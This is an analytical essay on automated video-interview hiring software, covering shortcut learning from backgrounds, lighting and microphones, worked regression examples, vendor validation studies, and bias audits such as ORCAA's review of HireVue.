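Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical example that is closer to hiring. A model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Something similar could happen if a vendor pooled interviews from two employers, one of which attracted stronger candidates and recorded them with a different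 app. The model could then give higher scores to candidates whose videos had that app's picture quality.

Collecting more videos would not necessarily help. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts, because objects really do tend to appear in particular surroundings, such as cows on grass. The size of Retorio's training set, over 12,000 people, is therefore not much reassurance by itself.

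Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes a held-out test but fails under different conditions. This definition fits less well when the labels are biased. If raters consistently give higher scores to people in tidy rooms, a model that does the same will keep matching their ratings, even on recordings from a new source. The model's failure shows up only when its scores are compared with a better measure of the trait.

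### A worked example with a tidy room

A small calculation shows how much weight a model might give to the room. Let T be a candidate's true conscientiousness and B the quality of the background. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.3, so conscientious people tend to have slightly better backgrounds. The software measures B exactly. It sees conscientiousness only through the candidate's behaviour in the interview,

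X = T + noise,

where the noise also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to T and B. Half the variation in behaviour is therefore noise.

Suppose the developer has ideal labels, namely the true T of everyone in the training set, and fits the model score = aX + bB. The average squared error is smallest when the remaining errors are uncorrelated with both inputs. This gives one equation for each input:

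2a + 0.3b = 1

0.3a + b = 0.3

The 2 is the variance of X, and the numbers on the right are the covariances of X and B with the label. The solution is

score = 0.48X + 0.16B.

The labels are unbiased, but the model still gives some weight to the room because behaviour is a noisy measure of how careful a person is. A rambling answer may come from a careless person or from a careful person on a bad day, and the room is weak evidence of which. A model that ignored the room would make larger errors on average. If the software averaged four answers with independent noise, the weight on the room would fall to 0.06, and with no noise it would be zero.

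Now suppose the raters like good backgrounds, so that the label is T + 0.5B. The right-hand sides of the equations become 1.15 and 0.8, and the solution is

score = 0.48X + 0.66B.

The weight on the room now includes the raters' whole preference. A candidate whose room background is two standard deviations below average loses 1.3 points instead of 0.3. Averaging four answers to measure behaviour better would only lower the weight from 0.66 to 0.56.

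An employer could defend the smaller weight. If the variables are normally distributed, candidates who get the same score from the model trained on ideal labels are equally conscientious on average, whatever their rooms look like. But of two equally conscientious candidates, the one with the worse room will on average get the lower score. I find that hard to justify to the candidate, particularly when the employer could reduce the effect by asking more questions.

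### Equally accurate models can behave differently

In this example, the most accurate model has to use the room, so every competent developer with the same data would arrive at roughly the same weights. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They study a different problem, underspecification, in which a training procedure could return many models that do about equally well on a held-out test.

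Suppose everyone who spoke confidently in the training videos also happened to sit in a bright room. A model could fit the labels equally well using confidence, brightness or any mixture of the two. Which it uses may depend on the random numbers that training starts from. The choice affects the model's scores only when confidence and brightness don't occur together, such as when a confident speaker applies from a dark room.

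D'Amour and colleagues showed that this happens in realistic systems. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The models were similarly accurate on the standard test, but their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Job candidates also often use cameras that were not in a video assessment model's training data.

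Another of their experiments used BERT, the language model that preceded RoBERTa, on which HireVue's scorer is based. They trained 100 versions to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the versions differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions. The correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

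A hiring vendor can retrain its model on the same interviews and get the same held-out accuracy, yet the new model can respond differently to glasses or accents. A reassuring test of the old version is therefore weak evidence about the new one. Such underspecification is easier to fix than a structural failure, because when several models are equally accurate, the vendor can pick one that ignores the background without losing accuracy on its usual test.

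### Shortcuts in multimodal models

The multimodal models that are replacing older scorers learn from far more varied data, but they still learn shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly because of a spurious link, covering 124 types of link. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. The questions were deliberately chosen because GPT-4o, a leading model, got them wrong, so this score does not measure general accuracy, and newer models may do better. Further training on examples built around such links raised accuracy to 78.4%, which suggests that models can learn to avoid shortcuts more broadly.

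Features of sound can also act as shortcuts. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models that judge the quality of speech. Some clips were made 6 decibels louder, roughly the effect of moving from 60 to 30 centimetres from a microphone. All five models that compare clips in pairs favoured the louder version, on average 58% of the time, with a tie counting as half a win. Human listeners favoured it 61% of the time, so the models may simply reflect human preference. But the models favoured a richer wording of the same sentence 71% of the time, compared with 55% for people.

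The preference for loudness mostly disappeared when models scored clips one at a time. A hiring tool that compares candidates directly might therefore be more sensitive to the microphone than one that scores each candidate separately. The models' written explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the judgement, so an employer probably won't discover the shortcut by reading them.

The clearest evidence of a learned association comes from Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*. They gave nine models synthetic recordings of native speech, first alone and then with a portrait of a white, Black or Korean person, all with the same grey polo shirt and studio background. On a four-level scale from heavily accented to native, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of English speech fell by an average of 0.87 levels when the portrait showed a Korean person,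 but barely changed when it showed a white or Black person. The recording was identical, so the lower rating can't reflect a real accent. An image of random noise shifted ratings differently in the models tested, so the effect isn't just a reaction to having a picture.

The effect did not appear in every model or every rating. Three of the nine models gave the same average fluency rating with and without a portrait, though some of them may have put nearly every clip in one category. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of professional expertise for English speech rose with either portrait, by 5.3 points out of 100 for a Korean person and 4.7 for a white person. The model wrongly attributed an accent to speakers shown as Korean, but it did not rate their expertise lower than that of speakers shown as white.

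A learned link between an accent and local topics can help a model answer questions about culture, though the same link would be spurious in a rating of someone's teamwork. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) found that two models answered questions about some countries' cultures better when the questions were asked in the matching accent. Qwen's accuracy rose by 2.8% with an Indonesian accent and 3.6% with a Japanese one. The paper attributes this to training data in which accented English often occurs together with local topics.

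*VIBE* suggests that such links do not always affect hiring judgements. In its main accent test, only one of 12 models changed its reviews of job candidates by a statistically significant amount, and four showed no measurable difference. In a second collection of recordings, seven models showed significant differences, but most were small.

A high score on a test also doesn't guarantee that a model uses all its inputs. *MMGist* (2026) gave five recent models the questions from a test about diagrams without the diagrams, and they still got 66.7% right. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, 2026) had six models judge speech from a written description of its acoustic features that included labels from specialist software. When the labels were wrong, five of the models identified the speaker's emotion correctly at most 10% of the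 time. A video interview model could similarly agree with human raters mainly because of the transcript, even if it used the face and voice badly.

### Which fault each case supports

Applied to the cases in hiring, the theory explains some much better than others.

| Case | Fault the evidence supports | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| BR's edited videos, Retorio | Sensitivity to irrelevant properties of the picture | How the model came to react to them |
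| German answers, MyInterview and Curious Thing | No effective check on the input | Which features produced the scores |
| Transcripts of non-native and deaf speakers | Measurement error | How often it changes a hiring decision |
| Accents in general-purpose multimodal models | Learned association with accent | Whether hiring products share it |

The bookshelf case is the best candidate for a shortcut in a commercial product. The German interviews are weaker evidence of shortcuts. A model returns a score for any numerical input, so even one that had learned exactly the right features from English interviews could give a meaningless score to a German one.

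Transcription errors arise before scoring, and Hickman and colleagues found little sign that scoring models also learn to penalise garbled text. There is too little evidence to classify Louise Kennedy's failed English test as shortcut learning or not.

The accent results support a learned association more directly because developers are unlikely to have written a rule that lowers ratings for a face or an accent. The size of the effect depends on the model and the task.

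### What a black-box test leaves open

BR's experiment was a black-box test, because the journalists could see the scores but not the model. If changing only the background changes the score, and repeated runs rule out chance, then the score depends on the background. The test doesn't show what in the training caused that dependence.

In the worked example, improving the background by one standard deviation raises the score by 0.66 when raters reward good backgrounds. Perfectly fair labels would produce the same rise if background quality had a correlation of 0.8 with conscientiousness and the noise in behaviour had a variance of 1.7. A correlation that strong is unlikely in real life, but a small or unrepresentative training set might contain it. A tester who changes only the background can't tell whether the rise comes from biased raters or from a correlation in the training data.

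Escalante and colleagues describe an occlusion analysis, which masks one part of the picture or sound at a time and measures how the prediction changes. This helps a little, because it can show that a model relies on the wall behind the candidate, but it doesn't explain why. To find out, someone would have to examine the training videos and have people rate the same answers in different rooms. The vendor could also retrain the model several times from different random starting values. If every version gave higher scores to candidates with bookshelves behind them, the cause would probably lie in the data or the labels, whereas if only some did, underspecification would be the better explanation.

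Random variation, rather than shortcut learning, could plausibly explain the glasses result and much of what Privacy International saw at Talenteria. It is a less convincing explanation for BR's edited videos, and it can hardly explain the results of Kim and colleagues, who compared hundreds of recordings with and without each type of portrait.

Brittle preprocessing, such as a misplaced facial landmark, is a more plausible explanation for the effects of changes near the face. That would be a measurement error, like a wrong word in a transcript, and retraining the personality model on fairer labels wouldn't fix it. I think the bookshelf effect is more likely a learned reaction to the room, especially since Retorio trained its models on observers' impressions of whole people in video clips.

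The remaining possibility is that the developers wanted appearance to count, as Retorio has said of clothes and backgrounds. HireVue's chief science officer, by contrast, told Axios that its assessments do not evaluate candidates on appearance. If a company intends to predict first impressions, a model that rewards a bookshelf may be working as intended. But nobody at Retorio appears to have decided how many points a bookshelf should earn. The company chose labels based on impressions, and the model learned to use whatever helped predict them.

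A model that accurately reproduces a room's effect on impressions of a candidate is useful for studying interviewers but harmful for selecting candidates. Escalante and colleagues, whose dataset also records impressions, wanted such models to help explain why a biased interviewer had turned someone down. They warned against building systems that deny people interviews because of their faces.

The instructions given to a general-purpose model can introduce the irrelevant factor. *AudioTrust* (2025) compared how audio models chose between job candidates and includes a reply in which a model preferred one candidate "using gender as the evaluation criterion". The reply described gender as a given criterion, so the model may have been following the request. A tester who finds a difference between groups should therefore check the instructions before blaming the training data.

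### Why hiring errors go uncorrected

An employer never learns how a rejected candidate would have done the job. If 1,000 people apply and 100 advance, the employer can observe the later performance of at most those 100. It may notice that some were poor choices, but it won't notice the people a spurious feature harms most, the good candidates whom the software ranked too low.

Continued use doesn't correct the software either. Booth and colleagues point out that models such as random forests and ordinary neural networks stay fixed once training ends, so processing another million interviews doesn't change them. A vendor can retrain them, but the new data may repeat the old mistakes. The Rainforest Journalism Fund describes interview software that compares applicants' words with those of current employees whom the company considers successful. If an earlier version helped select those employees,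 the vendor will be training the next version on people the earlier one rated highly.

Candidates have difficulty spotting an error because they see only one recording of themselves and often no score. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of automated interviews, applicants described feedback so generic that they doubted anyone had considered their individual answers. Advice to be more concise gives an applicant no reason to suspect that something like a lamp affected the assessment.

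The errors also fall repeatedly on the same people. A candidate who shares a bedroom, has a slow connection or can't afford a good microphone will usually have the same problem in the next interview. So will a deaf candidate whose speech the software transcribes badly. Different human interviewers make partly different mistakes. If three interviewers each had a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a candidate, independently of one another, the chance that all three would do so is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If three employers use the same model and it misjudges a candidate's voice, all three may reject that candidate.

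Applicants who hear about a cue can change it, which makes even a partly valid cue less useful. Suppose applicants in the worked example learned that backgrounds affect scores, and many put up a virtual bookshelf. The correlation between background and conscientiousness might fall from 0.3 to 0, because a bookshelf would now mainly indicate that a candidate had read about the software. The most accurate model would then give the background no weight, but the model already in use would keep adding 0.16B to every score, or 0.66B if it had learned from biased raters.

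## What vendors validate, and why it missed these failures

Employers rarely find out that a score was wrong, so candidates depend on the tests a vendor runs on its model. Psychologists call this validation, which means gathering evidence that a score measures what it is supposed to measure and predicts something the employer cares about. The evidence is usually a few correlations between the model's scores and human ratings of the same interviews, another measure of the same trait, later job performance, or the same person's scores from a second interview. A model that relies on the room or the microphone can do well on all of these, because none of them involves changing the recording while keeping the answer the same.

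The most detailed published studies don't cover the products that journalists tested. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) describes HireVue's models for 15 competencies, such as adaptability and dependability. The models score only the words of an answer. Four of the paper's five authors worked for HireVue. *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) is an academic study of Big Five models trained on the face, voice and words in mock interviews. *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal, 2020) describes how researchers at the testing company Aspiring Minds scored positive emotion, confidence and engagement from the faces and voices of 810 jobseekers, mostly in India, Britain and the United States.

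| Models | Agreement with raters | Same person, two interviews | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue, competencies | 0.66 | 0.72 | Job performance: 0.24 |
| Academic, Big Five | 0.40, or 0.37 in new samples | 0.50 | Some school grades and test results |
| Aspiring Minds, social skills | 0.65–0.68 | Not reported | Interview results: 0.29–0.56 |

The academic figures are averages for models trained on raters' judgements. None of the three studies reports whether a score changed when the same answer came with a different background or microphone. More recently, *Are automated video interviews smart enough?* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2025) examined the reliability, validity and bias of machine-scored cognitive ability.

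### Agreement with raters

In a held-out test, developers compute the Pearson correlation between the model's scores and the raters' average ratings for people who were not in the training data. A correlation of 1 means that the ratings rise with the scores in an exact straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

HireVue's average of 0.66 is a good result. The company hired 30 evaluators, trained them on each competency and had at least two of them rate every answer. Even so, the averaged ratings had an estimated reliability of only 0.66, so they contained a lot of noise that no model could predict. Hickman and colleagues' extraversion models correlated about 0.65 with the average rating of a human panel, well above their benchmark of 0.46 for a single rater. The comparison slightly favors the software, because an average of several people's ratings is easier to predict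 than one person's, but it suggests that software can stand in for a rater on this trait.

The tidy-room example shows what such a number can hide. The raters' label was T + 0.5B, where T is true conscientiousness and B is the quality of the background, and the two have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the label is

1 + 0.25 + (2 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 1.55.

The best model for predicting this label was 0.476X + 0.657B, with the weights now to three decimals, where X is the candidate's behaviour in the interview. X and B have covariances of 1.15 and 0.8 with the label, so the covariance of the score with the label is

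(0.476 × 1.15) + (0.657 × 0.8) = 1.07.

For a model fitted by least squares, this is also the variance of the score. The correlation with the ratings is therefore

1.07 / √(1.07 × 1.55) = 0.83.

A model that ignores the background ranks people by X alone. X has a variance of 2, so its correlation with the ratings is

1.15 / √(2 × 1.55) = 0.65.

Any developer who looked only at the held-out test would choose the first model. But the order reverses when the standard is the true trait. The model that uses the background then scores

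(0.476 + 0.657 × 0.3) / √1.07 = 0.65,

and the model that ignores it scores 1 / √2 = 0.71. The first model looks better because it reproduces the raters' taste in rooms. If a candidate with a middling score moved to a room two standard deviations worse and gave the same answers, the first model would drop that candidate from the 50th percentile to about the 10th.

Testing on a different group of people is stricter. Hickman and colleagues trained models on one set of mock interviews and applied them to others with different questions. Two of the groups were students and one was online workers. The average correlation fell only from 0.40 to 0.37, which is evidence against the models having mainly learned the quirks of one study. But the researchers acknowledge that the consistency might partly reflect "shared stereotypes based on physical appearance".

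Singhania and colleagues tried to keep spurious features out from the start, which is unusual. They asked five psychologists which facial movements could plausibly signal each skill, such as an upward curl of the lips for positive emotion, and built one set of models from those movements only. They then trained a neural network that could use whatever predicted the ratings. For confidence and engagement, the restricted models did just as well as the network (0.68 against 0.66), so the researchers preferred them.

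But the restriction applied only to the facial measures. The software also computed nearly 2,000 measures of the sound, which the psychologists did not screen because people can't readily interpret them. When the researchers shuffled the sound measures between candidates, the restricted confidence model's correlation with the ratings dropped by 0.26, compared with 0.03 when they shuffled the facial measures. The confidence score therefore depended mainly on the unscreened sound measures, many of which can change with the microphone.

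### Other measures of the same trait

Convergent validity is the correlation of a score with another measure of the same trait, such as a questionnaire or a colleague's description. Liff and colleagues instead use the term for agreement between the model and the human evaluators, so their convergent validity of 0.66 is the same figure as the held-out result.

Hickman and colleagues also trained models to predict a more independent measure, how people described themselves on personality questionnaires, and these models did worse. In new samples, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.07 with the questionnaires. The human raters' judgements also matched the questionnaires poorly, with correlations of 0.33 for extraversion and only 0.09 for conscientiousness.

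A rating from a few minutes of video and a questionnaire score evidently measure quite different things, even when both are called conscientiousness. The raters aren't necessarily wrong, since people may flatter themselves on a questionnaire about a trait most would like to have. Conscientiousness is also the trait that changed in BR's tests with both the glasses and the bookshelf.

A model that uses the room visible in a recording can still pass a convergent test if the second measure comes from people watching the same recording. In the example, a new panel with the same preference for certain backgrounds would again favour the wrong model. A questionnaire filled in at home would avoid this problem because the webcam doesn't affect the answers.

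Researchers usually also check that a score for one trait correlates less with measures of other traits than with measures of its own. This check can sometimes expose a feature that raises every score at once. One of Aspiring Minds' early models for positive emotion predicted ratings of engagement (0.58) about as well as ratings of positive emotion (0.57), and the researchers replaced it with the neural network. HireVue's communication score correlated more strongly with HireVue's other competency scores (0.74 on average) than with evaluators' ratings of communication (0.66).

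Clean recordings would produce this pattern if they raised every score, but so would several more ordinary causes that Liff and colleagues suggest. The evaluators rated communication together with the other competency in each answer, and candidates who explain things clearly also give better evidence of everything else. The correlations alone can't distinguish the effect of recording quality from the effect of explaining things clearly.

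### Job performance

For an employer, criterion validity matters most. Liff and colleagues collected performance data, ranging from sales revenue per marketing dollar to supervisors' ratings, on 1,124 people at five organisations. The correlations with the automated scores were between 0.20 and 0.27, averaging 0.24. They cite a meta-analysis of 105 results in which the average for human-rated structured interviews was 0.32. Neither average is corrected for the fact that employers mostly observe the people they hired, which tends to make correlations smaller.

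If scores and performance are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.24 means that about 58% of people with above-median scores also perform above the median. A correlation of 0.32 would make it 60%, and no correlation would make it 50%. The software predicted performance somewhat less well than the average structured interview, but it was much cheaper and did better than chance in every sample. These results support the software, and earlier research on automated interviews had offered almost no evidence of this kind.

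The comparison is indirect, because no human interviewers rated the same candidates at those five organisations. Four of the five samples came from call centres, where speaking clearly is a large part of the work, so the result may not apply to jobs such as accounting.

Criterion validity can't rule out a spurious feature either. Suppose conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.35 with performance in some job, and the room has no further connection with it. The model that uses the background then correlates

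0.65 × 0.35 = 0.23

with performance, and the model that ignores it

0.71 × 0.35 = 0.25.

Either correlation would look respectable next to the published 0.24. With 1,124 people, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.03, so a study of that size could easily rank the two models in the wrong order. In practice, the vendor would probably have only one model, so it would see a useful correlation and have nothing to compare it to.

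The performance measure may also contain the same bias as the score. If customers give lower satisfaction ratings to call-centre agents with an unfamiliar accent, a model that penalises the accent will predict those ratings better. Hickman and colleagues similarly warn that a model trained directly on supervisors' ratings would inherit any prejudice in them.

Aspiring Minds tested its scores against interview results and left job performance for later work. At three companies hiring product engineers, the three scores together correlated 0.40, 0.29 and 0.56 with interview results. Staff at the first two companies held their own interviews, but staff at the third rated the same videos that the software had scored, so a dark room or a crackling microphone could have influenced both the ratings and the scores. The third company also had only 56 candidates, and a regression with three scores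 can fit such a small group partly by chance.

### Repeating the interview

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores in two interviews. A low value means that much of the score depends on the occasion. Among people who applied through HireVue more than once, reliability averaged 0.72 and ranged from 0.51 for safety and compliance to 0.82 for communication. For comparison, both studies cite human interviews held a year apart, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.35. HireVue's candidates typically came back within a week or two, which explains part of the difference, but software also removes variation between interviewers.

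Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants* quotes Hickman as saying that automated interviews "potentially represent an objective, consistent method for evaluating candidates". Consistency is a genuine advantage, though a model can be consistent about the wrong thing. In the example, suppose everyone repeats the interview in the same room, with new random noise in their behaviour. The model that ignores the background has a retest correlation of 1 / 2 = 0.50, because half the variation in behaviour is noise. For the model that uses the background, the covariance between the two scores is

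0.476² + 0.657² + (2 × 0.3 × 0.476 × 0.657) = 0.85,

and dividing by the score's variance gives 0.85 / 1.07 = 0.79. The room makes this score look much more reliable, since the wall behind the candidate doesn't have good and bad days. If everyone moved to a new room for the second interview, and the two rooms had nothing in common beyond their link with the person's conscientiousness, the correlation would fall to 0.42.

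Hickman and colleagues measured reliability with 99 students who answered the same questions twice, on average 16 days apart. All recorded both interviews in the laboratory, which kept the experiment clean but removed most of the differences between settings such as a quiet office and a shared kitchen. The extraversion models were the most reliable, at 0.70, and agreed best with the raters. In all three training samples, higher average loudness raised the extraversion score. Loudness also depends on the distance to the microphone, which probably varied much less in the laboratory than it would at home.

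The agreeableness models have a similar weakness. In every sample, they gave higher scores to voices with a high harmonics-to-noise ratio, which compares the regular part of the sound with the rest. Hoarseness lowers this ratio, and background noise from a fan can lower it too. Emotional stability scores had a retest correlation of only 0.23, so an applicant whose score changed between two interviews would have little reason to suspect the lighting in particular.

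### HireVue drops facial analysis

HireVue's models once measured facial movements such as smiles and furrowed brows. The company stopped including this analysis in new assessments in early 2020 (March, according to SHRM) but announced the change only on 12 January 2021, together with the results of an outside audit by the consultancy ORCAA. Drage and Mackereth write that the removal followed an audit, but HireVue (2021) presented it in its press release as an independent decision.

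The company's stated reason was that, for most jobs, visual analysis correlated far less with performance than other parts of the assessment did (Zuloaga, 2021, *Industry leadership*). Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, wrote that language processing had improved so much that including non-verbal data no longer added significant predictive power. She told SHRM that people's faces and words often correspond closely. She said facial movements did correlate with performance in certain customer-facing jobs, perhaps because smiling mattered there, but the information was mostly unnecessary.

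HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, gave another reason for dropping face analysis. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, had filed a complaint about the company with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, and the face analysis had drawn wide criticism. "It was adding some value for customers, but it wasn't worth the concern," he said in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021). The two explanations are broadly compatible, since the benefit had shrunk and the damage to the company's reputation had grown, but neither concerns whether a score changed when a candidate put on glasses.

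HireVue had tested added value, meaning how much better the predictions become when a model receives an extra input. A feature that adds little by this measure can still do harm. Suppose the labels in the tidy-room example are perfectly fair, so that the best model is 0.48X + 0.16B. Its correlation with the true trait is 0.72, compared with 0.71 for behaviour alone, a gain most analysts would call negligible. But a middling candidate who moved to a room two standard deviations worse would fall from the 50th percentile to about the 33rd. The average gain hides this loss because most people's rooms are close to average, and the loss is concentrated on the people with unusually bad ones.

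When labels are biased, a test of added value can lead a company to keep the wrong feature. With such labels, the background raises agreement with the ratings from 0.65 to 0.83, so a company that relied on ratings would conclude that it should keep the picture. HireVue says it looked at job performance, which is a better standard.

Whatever the motive, removing the picture protected candidates from errors like the bookshelf effect. In the example, it also keeps the raters' bias from changing the ranking. Without the background, a model fitted to the biased labels becomes 0.58X instead of the 0.50X it would learn from fair ones, which stretches the candidates' scores but doesn't change their order. HireVue's evaluators saw the rooms in the videos, but a model that works from a transcript can reproduce their reactions to the rooms only if people in bad rooms also use different words.

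In early 2021, after the removal, pauses and tone of voice were still small factors in the models, and Zuloaga told SHRM that the company was reviewing them for bias. The models that Liff and colleagues describe also exclude tone, so a microphone or an accent can change the score mainly through transcription.

### Missing recordings and buyers who can't test

Validation also misses recording problems because researchers remove the worst recordings before calculating the correlations they publish. Across their four samples, Hickman and colleagues lost 92 participants, about 7%, to technical problems such as missing sound. Singhania and colleagues removed videos that raters called unclear, and for their neural network they also dropped any video in which the software found a face in fewer than 70% of the frames.

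Parker told Wired that HireVue automatically refers candidates with spotty internet connections to a human. That is the right response to a broken recording, but it only partly solves the problem, because the software must first detect the fault and a recording with a steady echo may appear usable.

Vendors can also test only the effects of factors they have recorded. Zuloaga told Wired that HireVue checks for bias by gender, race and age, but acknowledged that effects of income, education or a stutter may be harder to detect. Similarly, a company that doesn't record which microphone each candidate used can't compare scores from good and bad microphones.

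The companies that sell the software do most of this work themselves. That doesn't make the results false, and HireVue deserves credit for publishing weak figures as well as strong ones in a peer-reviewed journal. Liff and colleagues also offer other researchers the anonymised predictors (the numbers that go into the scoring model), but keep the videos and transcripts private. An outsider can therefore recompute the correlations but can't test whether a worse microphone would have changed the predictors.

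Employers are in an even weaker position to test these models. To measure criterion validity, they need performance data on people they have already hired. HireVue's five samples had only 165 to 292 people each, although large organisations supplied several of them, and many customers will never hire that many people for one job. Parker told SHRM in 2021 that HireVue had thousands of models customised for particular roles and companies, and that publishing them would not help because they weren't interchangeable. By the same logic, a good result for one model is weak evidence that another works. The newer competency models are meant to work across jobs and organisations, so they are easier to test centrally.

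Hickman and colleagues' list of what a vendor should tell its customers includes the source of the training labels, the questions in the training interviews and, where customers can write their own questions, evidence from interviews with new questions. A vendor that adjusts its model for one customer should validate the adjusted model again. An employer with all of this information would know far more than most do, but the list doesn't specifically ask for results under different recording conditions.

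Vendors' marketing gives buyers little reason to ask about validation. Drage and Mackereth found that vendors' white papers, which should in principle be authoritative research, openly promoted the product, often in scientific language. They argue that simplified accounts of the technology, allusions to science and product endorsement can together mislead customers about what a product can do. They chose HireVue, Retorio and MyInterview partly because of earlier bad press, and they searched the companies' material for terms such as "bias" and "diversity", not for validation results. Their study is therefore good evidence of how these firms market their products as fair, but it provides little evidence of how they test accuracy.

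Claims of objectivity may also conflate consistency with relevance to the job. Software can apply the same rule to every candidate, which a tired interviewer can't, and retest correlations support that claim. Those correlations don't show that the rule concerns anything relevant to the job, though a buyer who hears "objective" may well assume that too.

Far less is known about the products that failed in public. Curious Thing's co-founder said nobody had tested the system in German, so that gap is documented. MyInterview's and Retorio's internal tests are private, and their resemblance to the published studies can only be inferred. Either company may have tested altered recordings without disclosing it. Retorio, which defended letting appearance count, could have tested the bookshelf's effect, seen the conscientiousness score rise and left the model unchanged.

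## What bias audits and the law examine

An outside auditor could find problems that a vendor's own validation missed, but most audits of hiring software only compare selection rates between groups. For example, they check whether the software selects women less often than men, or Black applicants less often than white applicants. A model can pass this kind of audit even if its scores depend on an irrelevant detail, such as a lamp on the candidate's desk.

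### The four-fifths rule

Most US audits use the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning that an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a disadvantage. A low ratio can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

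Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and a fifth of each group records their videos in dim light. The applicants in dim light are as able as the others, but the software gives dark videos lower scores. It selects 55% of the men and 49.5% of the women who record in good light, but only 30% of the men and 27% of the women who record in dim light.

| Applicants | Number | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
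|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,000 | 450 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Good light | 1,600 | 836 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Dim light | 400 | 114 | 29% | 0.55 |

The software passes a standard audit because the audit includes only the first two rows. If the software had selected the 400 people in dim light at the same rate as everyone else, it would have selected 209 of them, so the lighting kept 95 people from being selected.

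The four-fifths rule would flag the effect of dim light only if dim light were far more common in one group. Suppose the software selected both sexes at the men's rates for dim and good light, and a fifth of the men had dim light. The women's impact ratio would fall below 0.8 only if more than 60% of them had dim light.

Effects in opposite directions are even harder to find. If glasses lower some women's scores and bookshelves raise others', the women's selection rate may not change. An auditor could calculate a separate rate for applicants with glasses or poor microphones, but employers rarely record which applicants these are.

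Auditors usually also check whether chance could explain a gap. For two groups of n people with selection rates s₁ and s₂ and a combined rate p, the test statistic is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(2p(1 − p) / n).

For the men and women in the table, this gives

0.05 / √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525 / 1,000) = 2.2.

A value above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, so the gap between men and women is probably not due to chance. The ratio of 0.90 still passes the four-fifths rule.

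### The ORCAA audit of HireVue

HireVue was among the first companies to hire an outside firm for a bias audit, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). The firm, ORCAA, belongs to Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. ORCAA did the audit in April and May 2020, and HireVue published the results in January 2021.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one type of HireVue product, a ready-made assessment for early-career candidates. Candidates answered questions on webcam and played psychometric games, and the software scored them on eight competencies, such as dependability and problem solving. The employer then ranked the candidates. It invited the highest-ranked to an in-person interview and rejected the lowest-ranked, and a human reviewer considered the rest. The audit left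 out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as sales for a particular employer.

ORCAA describes its method as an extended conversation. It first defined the use case and read HireVue's documentation. It then asked stakeholders how the software could fail. These stakeholders included HireVue's teams, a customer, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA and HireVue placed the concerns on a grid to identify the most serious, and drew up tasks to address them.

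ORCAA's auditors did not examine the code or training data for HireVue's algorithm, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told The Markup that the company had not limited the auditors' access and that ORCAA had focused on how the algorithm affected people.

ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Much of the support for this conclusion came from HireVue's existing checks. HireVue applied the four-fifths rule and a significance test by race, ethnicity, gender and age, and would not release a model that failed both. If the evidence was partial or inconclusive, it advised employers not to use the assessment to reject anyone. It also removed variables that correlated strongly with race, gender or age and added little to the prediction. A measurement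 that depends on the microphone could pass all these checks.

ORCAA also found that the models accurately predicted the scores trained reviewers would have given, but this agreement has the same limits as it does in a vendor's own validation.

Accent was the closest thing to a spurious feature that the audit examined. HireVue had compared native and non-native English speakers but not yet regional accents, and it was working with a transcription vendor to learn how accents affected the scores. ORCAA marked both tasks as in progress and gave no results.

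The audit led to one change in how HireVue handled difficult recordings. The software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because the voice was inaudible or the answer was too short. An analysis during the audit found that this happened more often to candidates from some ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and then let the algorithm score them. This equalized the groups' rates of human review, but it doesn't show that the new automated scores were right.

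None of the steps in ORCAA's report tested the same answer with different lighting, backgrounds or microphones. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's account of the improvements HireVue had made, without checking them independently.

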